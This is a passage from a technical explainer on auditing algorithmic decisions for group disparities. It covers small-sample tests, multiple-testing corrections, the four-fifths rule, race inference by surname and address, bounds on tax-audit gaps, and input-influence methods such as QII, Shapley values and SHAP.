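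Verdicts near a threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Model, Different People* compared 60 pass-or-fail verdicts on whether a gap exceeded 5 points across runs of the same models with different numerical settings. Changing the settings reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts where the 95% interval contained the 5-point limit, and none of the 43 where it did not. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and most of the contrast came from simple models of tabular data. Even so, the result is another reason to print the interval next to the verdict.

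### Very small groups

The z-test relies on an approximation that fails when counts are small. Suppose a program selects 2 of 10 women and 7 of 10 men. The z-statistic is 2.25 and the p-value is 0.025, so the 50-percentage-point gap appears significant.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 people from 20. In 5,860 of them, two or fewer of the nine are women, and in another 5,860, seven or more are. If sex played no part, the chance of a result at least this uneven would be 11,720/167,960, or 0.07, which isn't significant. The test holds the number of selections fixed, which suits an employer with exactly nine places. When the number could have varied, its p-values tend to be too large.

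Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method if any of the four counts, selected and rejected in each group, is below 30. It initially treats every selection rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely for each group, updates this with the data, and draws many pairs of plausible rates to see how the gap varies. For the 20 applicants, it gives a 1.5% chance that the women's underlying rate is the higher one. That is low enough to reject parity, which the z-test also does but Fisher's test does not. The choice of test belongs in the audit plan because an auditor who tried all three could pick the result they preferred.

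Some groups are too small for any test to show a significant disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before its disadvantage is significant. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time. A university that admits one applicant in ten could therefore reject all 30 applicants from a minority without the disadvantage being significant. If the system rejects half of all people, 9 rejections in a group of 10 are enough for significance.

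Other methods use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) smooths a small group's results with data from a reference group. This makes the estimates steadier, but if the reference group is also the comparison group, it brings the two rates closer and may hide the gap the auditor is looking for.

Pooling several years of decisions or waiting for more applicants is often better. If neither is possible, the auditor can publish the counts and say that they are too small to settle the question.

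### Testing many groups

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level on groups that the program treats identically, the chance that at least one result is significant is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0025 for a group to be flagged. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used in their hiring study, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, equal to its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and every group ranked before it. This table applies the method to eight invented p-values.

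| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.019 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.031 | No |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.038 | No |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.044 | No |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No |

The auditor would flag five groups without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and only one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of groups or jobs to investigate further, where a few false alarms do little harm. Bonferroni makes more sense if each flag amounts to a public accusation. Both work only if the auditor counts every test, including those with no significant result.

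### Why absolute gaps are too large on average

Small samples also tend to inflate group disparity because it is an absolute value. Suppose a program selects half of all women and half of all men in the long run, and an auditor samples 50 of each. Women will have the higher selection rate in some samples and men in others, so the signed differences average out to zero. The absolute differences can't cancel because none of them is negative. They average about 8 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

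When the true gap is zero, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error. This average falls to 2.5 points with 500 people in each group and to 0.8 points with 5,000. Ranking employers by group disparity therefore tends to make small employers look worse than large ones, even if they all use the same program. The bias almost disappears when the true gap is several times the standard error, as it probably is in the running example. Keeping the gap's sign avoids the problem and lets an auditor average several years' results without accumulating the error.

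*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, which found the same upward bias in summaries of many groups, offers a correction for one of them, the variance between groups. The observed variance equals the true variance plus, on average, the sampling variance of the groups' rates, so the correction subtracts an estimate of the latter:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \text{average of } \frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}$$

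Here $r_k$ is the selection rate of group $k$ and $n_k$ is its size. For the four ethnic groups in the earlier example, with rates of 40%, 30%, 37.5% and 55%, the correction reduces the standard deviation between groups from 10.5 to 9.8 percentage points. With many very small groups, it could remove most of the apparent variation.

Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, makes the problem worse. The analyst repeatedly draws new samples at random from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. Each draw adds chance variation to what the data already contain. The researchers simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups with identical true performance. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not help. When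 the researchers subtracted it for both the original sample and the redraw, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

The researchers also tested the intervals on real data. They trained a model to predict income from US census records and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The ordinary intervals indicated clear variation between groups, but the corrected intervals included zero variation.

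### False alarms under the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths threshold is the same for 50 applicants as for 50,000. If a program selects 50% of both groups in the long run, two groups of 50 will have a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 in about a quarter of samples. At a selection rate of 10%, this happens in about 69% of samples, because only about five people are selected from each group.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after the guidelines appeared. Irwin Greenberg published *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* in *Management Science* in 1979. In the same issue, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed how to calculate the exact chances of a false alarm and of a miss when the number of places is fixed.

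Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who select applicants in two stages. In one set of simulations, minority and majority applicants had identical score distributions, so any adverse impact the rule flagged was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, the rule gave false alarms between 10% and 35% of the time at low selection rates. Applying a significance test after each alarm removed most of the false ones. In other simulations, employers used a cognitive ability test and then an interview, with realistic score differences between groups. The rule flagged about 75% of those cases, but mostly because the groups' scores differed.

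The rule also misses real gaps. If the true rates are 35% and 50%, a ratio of 0.7, two groups of 50 will show a ratio of at least 0.8 nearly 30% of the time. A significance test would miss the gap even more often, in about two thirds of samples. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant result therefore reduces false alarms but misses more real gaps. This is reasonable for an agency deciding whom to accuse, but less so for an employer checking its own program, because the employer can easily look into a doubtful case.

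A cruder check is to recalculate the ratio as if the employer had selected one more person from the protected group and one fewer from the other. In the smallest sample above, the selections would become 7 of 20 and 11 of 30, and the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.95, so changing one selection in each group would remove the apparent failure.

One argument for the rule is its simplicity. Roth and colleagues recount that the committee that first suggested it thought statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people who had to enforce the law. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, notes that ignoring sampling error makes the rule usable in enforcement but also quick to flag disparities in small samples. Software can now run a significance test instantly, so simplicity is a weaker reason for using the ratio alone than it was in the 1970s.

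### When nobody recorded the group

Everything above assumes that the auditor knows each person's group, such as their sex or race, but often nobody has asked for this information. US law generally bars lenders from collecting data on race for loans other than mortgages, yet also forbids them to discriminate by race, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Tax returns do not include race either.

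Asking people their group is usually the best solution, but some will not answer, and those who do may be unrepresentative. Suppose the employer in the running example sends a voluntary survey after announcing its decisions, and 80% of the selected applicants reply but only 40% of the rejected ones. The employer receives replies from 96 selected and 112 rejected women, and from 216 selected and 132 rejected men. The apparent selection rates are 46% for women and 62% for men, so the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.74. The odds ratio stays at 0.52 because replying depends only on the decision. If selected women were also more willing to reply than selected men, the odds ratio would change too. Asking before the decision keeps the decision from affecting who replies.

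The main alternative is to infer membership from other records. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US regulators have used for race, combines a person's surname with their address:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose 60% of people with a person's surname are Black, and the person's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of everyone else. The two products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.6), or 27%. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when, for example, relatives with the same surname live near each other.

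Xin and colleagues checked BIFSG against the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported, giving each voter the most probable label.

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 433,825 | 280,480 (65%) | 140,072 (32%) |
| White | 1,238,168 | 82,036 (7%) | 1,126,267 (91%) |

The remaining voters in each row received other labels. Xin and colleagues report accuracy as the share of voters given each label who were labelled correctly, which was 74% for Black and 86% for white. These figures make the method look more accurate than the table does, because the method labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. Xin and colleagues also describe the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced, but 1.7 times as many voters were wrongly labelled white as were wrongly labelled Black.

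### Labelling people or weighting them

An auditor with such probabilities can assign each person to the more likely group and calculate the gap as usual. Alternatively, the auditor can split each person between the groups, so that someone with an 80% chance of being in a group counts as 0.8 of a member and 0.2 of a non-member.

Suppose 100 people from each of two areas apply for a loan. In the first area, 80 belong to the protected group and 20 do not, and in the second these numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives.

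In the first case, approval depends only on area, and the lender approves 30% of applicants in the first area and 50% in the second. It therefore approves 24 + 10 = 34 of the 100 group members and 6 + 40 = 46 of the 100 others, a true gap of 12 points. Labelling counts everyone in the first area as a group member and everyone in the second as a non-member, which gives rates of 30% and 50%, a gap of 20 points. Weighting gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34% for the group and 46% for the others, which matches the true gap.

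If approval depends only on membership, at 30% for group members and 50% for others in both areas, the true gap is 20 points. The overall approval rates are 34% in the first area and 46% in the second, so labelling gives a gap of 12 points. Weighting gives 36.4% for group members and 43.6% for others, a gap of 7.2 points.

| Approval depends only on | True gap | Labelling | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
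| Area | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Membership | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |

Weighting is correct if group members and others with the same information, here the same area, have the same approval rate. It understates the gap if group members are approved less often than their neighbours. There is no comparably simple condition under which labelling is correct. If its errors are unrelated to approval within each group, labelling mixes the two groups and understates the gap. If the errors depend on area and area affects approval, labelling can overstate the gap, because it counts approved group members in the richer area as outsiders.

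*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) introduced this analysis and the weighted method to explain a controversy about car loans. The US consumer finance regulator had used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a lender, and critics pointed to evidence that BISG overstated racial gaps. In the paper's most extreme example, a lender approves everyone in a rich area and nobody in a poor one, and 70% of each area's residents belong to one race, with a different majority race in each area. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but labelling all residents as their area's majority race gives a gap of 100 points.

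They then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They inferred race only from the applicant's neighbourhood. Labelling overstated the gaps between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants in neighbourhoods dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps.

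Regulators can make labelling stricter by leaving out anyone whose most likely group has a probability below a chosen threshold. In the mortgage data, this exaggerated the disparity even more. A threshold of 0.9 also excluded 63% of applicants, compared with 6.5% at 0.5. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two opposite errors happened to offset each other, so Chen and colleagues don't conclude that 0.5 is the right threshold.

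### Bounds on the gap in tax audits

Weighting understates a gap when group members do worse than others with the same estimated probability of membership. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used the weighted estimate as a lower limit and paired it with a method that overstates the gap. The second method fits a straight line to outcomes against the probability of membership, then takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

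In the lending example, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6. If approval depends only on area, the rates differ by 20 points, so the line gives a gap of 20/0.6, or 33 points. If approval depends only on membership, the rates differ by 12 points, so the line gives 12/0.6, or 20 points, which is the true gap. The third row below assumes that both matter, with approval 20 points lower in the first area and, within each area, 10 points lower for group members than for others.

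| Approval depends on | Weighting | True gap | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 12 | 12 | 33 |
| Membership | 7.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 15.6 | 22 | 43 |

The true gap always lies between the two estimates or equals one of them. Elzayn and colleagues proved that this holds in large samples under two conditions, provided that the probabilities themselves are accurate. Among people with the same estimated probability, group members must do no better than others. Among people who truly belong to the same group, those with a higher estimated probability must do no better than those with a lower one. (If both relationships run the other way, the two estimates swap roles.)

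The conditions fail in another example from Chen and colleagues, where a lender favours the disadvantaged group within each area, but most of that group lives in the area with low approval. The true gap is 10 points but weighting gives 18.4, so the weighted estimate is not a lower limit on the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000. The IRS did not know taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it with BIFSG. Weighting by these estimates gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a straight line gave a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

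To check the conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race. Both conditions held for North Carolina taxpayers as a whole. Black taxpayers had a higher audit rate than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and within each race the audit rate rose with that probability. Data from six other states gave similar results. The evidence was weaker for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. In North Carolina, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the supposed upper limit.

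The study also shows that a larger sample does little to correct the error from missing records. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate ran only from 0.81 to 0.82 points, but the two estimates differed by 0.53 points. An auditor who published only that interval would greatly understate the uncertainty.

Even the lower limit is large, so errors in inferring race can explain the gap only if the conditions fail badly. The gap was between 1.95 and 2.89 percentage points among people who claimed the tax credit and between 0.10 and 0.18 among everyone else. Differences in underreported tax do not fully explain it, because Black claimants had higher audit rates than other claimants who underreported similar amounts. In simulations, choosing audits to find wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants, but choosing them to find the most underreported tax of any kind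 did not.

Without such conditions, researchers may learn almost nothing about a gap from inferred race. Nathan Kallus and colleagues had earlier calculated the range of gaps consistent with the observed data. Elzayn and colleagues report that, for the tax audits, this range was too wide to establish even whether Black taxpayers had the higher audit rate.

### Recent work on inferred groups

Xin and colleagues found that using inferred rather than self-reported race overstated one disparity and understated another in the same dataset. They gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters' with self-reported race and $3.42 more with inferred race. The difference between Asian and white voters shrank from $2.04 to $1.77 when race was inferred.

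Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the Black–white difference to $1.71. The difference measured with inferred race was higher because both the labelling errors and the premiums were related to where people lived. After adjustment for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). Every premium in this dataset depends on area by construction, so the effect may be smaller where decisions depend more on individual records.

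*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that parity across inferred groups does not guarantee parity across true groups. Suppose the lender approves 40 of the 100 people in each of the two areas, so there is no gap between the inferred groups. In the first area it approves 24 of the 80 group members and 16 of the 20 others, and in the second it approves 2 of the 20 group members and 38 of the 80 others. In total it approves 26 of the 100 group members and 54 of the 100 others, a gap of 28 points. A developer who adjusts a model until the inferred gap disappears may therefore leave a large true gap.

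Some methods are meant to give a single corrected figure instead of limits. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents one and applies it to tax deductions for mortgage interest. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This is plausible for a tax deduction but less so for a hiring system that reads names, since the name itself may affect the decision.

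Asking even some people which group they belong to is often more useful than refining the method used to infer it. Suppose the employer in the running example had no record of sex and asked a random 250 of the 1,000 applicants. If 100 women and 150 men replied and their selection rates matched those of the full pool, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 27 percentage points. This interval is twice as wide as the one from complete records, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about names or addresses. The auditor could also use the replies to check whether limits calculated from inferred sex for all 1,000 applicants were likely to contain the true gap.

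## Tracing a disparity to the system's inputs

An auditor who has measured the 15-point gap and ruled out chance still doesn't know what produced it. The program might be responding to test scores, career breaks or the applicant's sex, and an employer who wants to narrow the gap or defend it needs to know which. Datta and colleagues designed QII to find out by having the auditor scramble one input at a time and measure how much the gap shrinks.

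### Randomising one input

An auditor with the black-box access described in the first section follows four steps:

1. Run the program on the real records and calculate the gap.
2. In every record, replace one input with the value from a randomly chosen member of the whole pool. Leave the other inputs alone.
3. Run the program on the altered records and calculate the gap again, counting each person in their original group.
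4. Subtract the second gap from the first.

In symbols, the influence of input $i$ is:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the group disparity, $X$ stands for the real records, and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the same records with random values $U_i$ in place of input $i$. Keeping the original group labels matters when the input is sex itself. A woman whose altered record lists her as male still counts as a woman, because the auditor wants to know how the program treats women.

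The hiring program at the moving company from the first section receives each applicant's gender and lifting ability. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, 60% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the load, and the program hires everyone who can.

| Input randomised | Men hired | Women hired | Gap | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points | |
| Gender | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 0 points |
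| Lifting ability | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 40 points |

Randomising gender changes no decisions, so its influence is zero. Because 40% of the whole pool can lift, randomising lifting ability gives everyone a 40% chance of being recorded as able to lift, and the gap disappears. A correlation would not distinguish the two inputs, since gender is correlated with hiring here even though the program doesn't use it.

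### Influence on each group

An input's influence on the gap is the difference between its influences on the two groups' outcomes. Let $r_m$ and $r_w$ be the selection rates of men and women, and $r'_m$ and $r'_w$ the rates after randomising. For the signed difference, rearranging the terms gives:

$$(r_m - r_w) - (r'_m - r'_w) = (r_m - r'_m) - (r_w - r'_w)$$

At the moving company, lifting ability adds 20 points to the men's rate (60 − 40) and takes 20 points from the women's (20 − 40), so its influence on the gap is 20 − (−20) = 40 points. How those 40 points divide between men and women depends on the makeup of the applicant pool. If men were 90% of the applicants, 56% of the pool could lift the load, so lifting ability would add only 4 points to the men's rate and take 36 from the women's, but its influence on the gap would still be 40 points.

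Both parts are worth publishing because two inputs can have the same effect on the gap but call for different remedies. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose use of income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap and also helps women.

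The equation can fail for group disparity because group disparity is an absolute value. It holds as long as the same group has the higher selection rate before and after randomising, except that the sign changes if that group is women. But suppose a program selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and randomising years of experience changes the rates to 40% and 50%. The signed difference moves from +10 to −10 points, so experience has an influence of 20 points. Group disparity is 10 points both times, so by that measure experience has no influence. An auditor can avoid this mistake by using the signed difference, or at least by looking at all four rates.

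### Inputs that act together

Randomising one input can miss influence that it shares with others. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 only for people who are both old and high-income. For a young person on a low income, changing either input alone never alters the result, but changing both can. In their census data, more than half of the 19,537 people they examined had no single input that could change their result.

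Duplicate inputs cause a similar problem for gaps. Suppose the moving company gives two lifting tests, everyone gets the same result on both, and the program hires anyone who passes either. If the auditor randomises the first test, the 40% of men who fail the second now have a 40% chance of being hired anyway, so the men's rate rises to 76%. The women's rate likewise rises to 52%. The gap falls from 40 to 24 points, so the first test has an influence of 16 points, as does the second. The two influences add up to 32 points, but randomising both tests together removes all 40.

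Datta and colleagues define the joint influence of a set of inputs by taking new values for the whole set from the same randomly chosen person. To divide a joint influence between the inputs, they use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing revenue among the members of a team. The auditor randomises the inputs one after another, notes how much each adds to the total effect, and averages over every possible order:

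$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\big[\iota(P_i(\sigma)\cup\{i\}) - \iota(P_i(\sigma))\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $\sigma$ is one order of them, and $P_i(\sigma)$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order. With the two lifting tests, whichever comes first removes 16 points and the other removes the remaining 24. Each test comes first in half of the orders, so each test's credit is the average, 20 points.

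The credits always add up to the full gap, because randomising every input at once gives each person the complete record of a random applicant, and both groups then have the same selection rate. The Shapley value is also the only rule whose credits add up to the full gap, that gives equal credit to inputs with equal effects, and that gives an input more credit when its added effects increase. But an input's credit doesn't predict the result of any particular change. For example, the first test's credit is 20 points, but randomising that test alone removes 16 points of the gap.

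### How many runs the estimate needs

A single random replacement for each person gives a noisy result. The exact calculation tries every value in the pool on every person. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the protected group, $D$ is the whole data set and $c(x,u_i)$ is the decision (1 or 0) on person $x$ with input $i$ taken from person $u$, the gap after randomising is:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|\,|D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{Y}}\sum_{u\in D}c(x,u_i) - \frac{1}{|D\setminus\mathcal{Y}|\,|D|}\sum_{x\notin\mathcal{Y}}\sum_{u\in D}c(x,u_i)\right|$$

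The version printed in the 2016 paper leaves out the division by $|D|$, the size of the data set. This is presumably a slip, because the paper's formula for individual outcomes includes it. For 1,000 applicants, the printed version would give a gap 1,000 times too large.

In the running example, the exact calculation takes a million decisions for each input. Datta and colleagues sample from these decisions instead, and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. For an average of $n$ independent decisions, the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. About 18,400 samples therefore give the auditor at least a 95% chance of estimating a rate to within one percentage point, however large the data set is.

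A gap is the difference between two rates, and the errors in both can add up. Guaranteeing the gap to within one point means estimating each rate to within half a point, which takes about 88,000 samples per group under Hoeffding's inequality. That bound is conservative, and the normal approximation used for the previous section's confidence intervals gives about 19,000 per group. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. With 37,000 samples, Datta and colleagues calculated influence on group disparity in under a second for three of their four kinds of classifier and in about four minutes for the slowest.

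More samples reduce only the error from drawing replacement values, not the chance variation in who applied.

### What the 2016 experiments found

To test the effect of leaving gender out, Datta and colleagues first trained four kinds of classifier to predict income from census data, once with gender as an input and once without. As the first section noted, they call the resulting disparity figures a difference in one place in the paper and a ratio in another.

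The correlations in the same table settle the question. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the correlation between decision and group, ignoring its sign, is:

$$\text{correlation} = \text{gap}\times\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{r(1-r)}}$$

Here $q$ is women's share of the data, about 33%, and $r$ is the overall rate of favourable results. Since $r(1-r)$ is never more than 0.25, the gap for logistic regression, with its reported correlation of 0.218, can be at most 23 points. The disparity figure of 0.286 is above that limit, so it must be a ratio, and a higher figure means the sexes are closer to parity. Combining each ratio with its correlation also gives the approximate gap.

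| Classifier | Ratio with gender | Ratio without gender | Gap with gender | Gap without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.286 | 0.295 | 18 points | 18 points |
| Support vector machine | 0.377 | 0.312 | 21 points | 19 points |
| Decision tree | 0.302 | 0.377 | 18 points | 20 points |
| Random forest | 0.315 | 0.302 | 19 points | 18 points |

Removing gender barely changed the gap in any of the four classifiers. For the decision tree, the ratio moved towards parity while the gap grew slightly, because the rates for both sexes rose. Most of the disparity remained because other inputs acted as proxies, meaning that they carried information about gender.

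To find out which proxies mattered, the researchers randomised the inputs one at a time. Their text and charts reverse the sign of their own definition. The definition subtracts the new gap from the original, so an input that widens the gap has a positive influence. The charts show the new gap minus the original, and the text accordingly describes most inputs to the income classifier as having a negative influence. These are the results with the signs that follow from the definition:

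| Gap | Input | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Between the sexes, income data | Marital status | +9 points |
| | Sex | +7 points |
| | Occupation, age, weekly hours and two education inputs | +2 points each |
| | Relationship | −9 points |
| Between races, arrests data | Race and sex | +1 point each |
| | Smoking history | −5 points |
| | Drug history | −8 points |

The inputs missing from the table had almost no influence. Marital status widened the income gap slightly more than sex did (9 points against 7). In the arrests data, randomising drug history widened the racial gap by 8 points, so the classifier's use of real drug histories had been narrowing it. This could happen if, for example, the race with fewer predicted arrests reported more drug use. Removing drug history because it correlates with race might therefore have increased the disparity.

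It is usually sensible to suspect that an input with a high influence on group disparity is a proxy, but it isn't always one, contrary to what Datta and colleagues write. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two groups take two courses, and in both groups ability is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The mark in the first course equals ability plus an extra point for members of one group, and the mark in the second equals ability alone.

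Suppose a college admits anyone whose first mark is higher than their second. This rule admits everyone in the favoured group and nobody in the other, a gap of 100 percentage points. Randomising the second mark cuts the gap to 50 points, even though that mark has the same distribution in both groups and so cannot be used on its own to guess a person's group. The second mark affects the gap because comparing it with the first cancels out ability, leaving only the extra point in the favoured group's first mark. An auditor looking for proxies should therefore also check whether an influential input is associated with the group. Whether using a proxy is justified is a separate legal question.

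### Where randomising can mislead

Randomising one input creates impossible combinations of inputs. The census data include both marital status and relationship, a category such as husband, wife or child. Randomising marital status alone produces husbands who have never married, and the measured influence depends partly on how the classifier handles such records. Marital status (+9) and relationship (−9) have the largest influences on the income gap, but this problem makes them hard to interpret as separate effects.

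The moving company's two tests show how much this can matter. Each applicant gets the same result on both tests, so the three programs below make identical decisions about every real applicant.

| The program hires people who pass | Influence of first test | Influence of second test | Joint influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 40 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| Both tests | 24 points | 24 points | 40 points |
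| Either test | 16 points | 16 points | 40 points |

The separate figures reflect real differences in the code, which would matter if the tests gave different results. They don't explain why women got fewer jobs this year, because the three programs treated those women identically. Treating closely linked inputs as one set avoids this problem, since their joint influence is the same in every row.

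Randomising an input also has a different effect from removing it and retraining the program. In another example from Dutta and colleagues, an admissions model receives two identical course marks, both associated with the protected group, and uses only the first. An experiment on the inputs attributes all of the disparity to the first mark. If the college removes that mark and retrains the model, the new model can use the second, and the disparity returns. An input's influence therefore describes the existing program, and only retraining shows what its replacement would do. This is another reason to doubt the claim by Datta and colleagues that an income classifier without the influential inputs would be fairer.

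In a third example, discrimination leaves no gap between groups. Suppose a college admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other, and half of each group scores high. Both groups have an admission rate of 50%, and randomising either input leaves both rates at 50%, so the QII of each input on group disparity is zero. Dutta and colleagues instead hold inputs at a constant value. If every applicant has the same score, the college admits all of one group and none of the other, which reveals the discrimination. The QII framework also allows constant replacements, so an auditor who finds no gap could try both random and constant values.

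Finally, QII changes a field in a record without accounting for what else would change in the person's life. Someone who marries may also change their working hours, but the experiment leaves the hours as they were. An influence of 40 points for lifting ability doesn't show whether the test measured lifting accurately, or whether men had been given more chances to train. If a manager makes the final choice from the program's list, the experiment also doesn't measure any disparity the manager adds.

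### Dividing up average scores with SHAP

SHAP is a free software package that uses Shapley values to explain individual predictions. For each person, it gives every input a credit, positive or negative, and the credits add up to the difference between that person's score and a baseline. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies this to groups. If $s_i$ is the credit for input $i$, the gap in average scores is:

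$$\text{average score of women} - \text{average score of men} = \sum_i\big[\text{average } s_i \text{ of women} - \text{average } s_i \text{ of men}\big]$$

The guide tests this on 10,000 simulated borrowers whose true risk of default is unrelated to sex. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the decomposition correctly traces the difference to reported income. But the decomposition would look the same if women really earned less, so, as the guide acknowledges, it cannot distinguish a faulty measurement from a real difference between groups.

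Errors in the training data are harder to trace. When the simulation under-reported women's defaults, no gap appeared at first, because none of the four inputs was associated with sex. After a shopping score associated with sex was added, the model used it to reproduce the error, and the decomposition attributed the resulting gap to the shopping score. The guide's remedy is to add sex as an input for diagnosis only. The decomposition then attributed the effect of the faulty default records to sex instead of the shopping score, while its attribution for a separate error in job histories did not change. This method is useful, but it worked in a simulation in which the true default rates were equal.

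The decomposition is also incomplete because it explains only average scores, which can be equal across groups even when selection rates differ. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves the stronger result that scores can be distributed differently in the two groups even if each input's credit has the same distribution in both.

For example, suppose a system has two inputs, each with a credit of +1 or −1 for every person. The two credits always match for men and always have opposite signs for women. Each credit is +1 for half of each group, so comparing one input at a time shows no difference between the groups. But the men's totals are +2 or −2 and every woman's total is 0, so a cut-off of 1 selects half of the men and no women. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes comparing the whole distribution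 of explanations between groups, which would detect this pattern. It treats equal explanations as a test of equal treatment, which it distinguishes from equal outcomes.

### Dividing up variation within groups

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022) object in *How Biased are Your Features?* that methods based on SHAP ignore the joint effects of inputs and that their attributions often don't add up accurately to the measured bias. Their alternative, the Fairness Influence Function, starts from the variance of decisions within each group. For a yes-or-no decision with selection rate $r$, the variance is $r(1-r)$, and dividing it by $1-r$ gives $r$. The gap between two groups' selection rates is therefore a difference between two scaled variances, and standard statistical methods can split each variance among inputs and combinations of inputs.

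In the main example, a decision tree uses fitness and income to decide who is eligible for health insurance. It accepts 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people, a gap of 53 points. The method attributes 35.5 points to fitness, 9.8 to income and 5.5 to the two together. These total about 51, and the remainder is estimation error. When the researchers lowered the income threshold for less fit applicants, the gap fell to 0.1 points. The method still attributed 32 points to fitness, but it now attributed −39 to income, so the new threshold offset the effect of fitness.

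Fairness Influence Functions and QII can attribute the same disparity to different inputs, because the first method analyses variation within each group and the second measures the effect of randomising an input. Suppose the program in the running example selects men who score above 50 and women who score above 70, and scores are distributed identically in both sexes, with 45% of each above 50 and 30% above 70. Randomising sex removes the whole 15-point gap, while randomising scores removes none of it, so QII attributes the gap to sex. Fairness Influence Functions would attribute the entire gap to the score, because sex doesn't vary within either group and so can't explain any variation there. QII is clearly the better choice here for an auditor looking for direct use of sex.

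Even methods based on the same principle can disagree about how much each input contributes to a disparity. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues trained a classifier on four inputs from the census income data and found that the true positive rate was 24 percentage points higher for men. They divided this gap among the inputs using five rules, two of which are shown in the table, converted to percentage points. The equal surplus rule assigns each input the gap it produces alone and splits the remainder equally.

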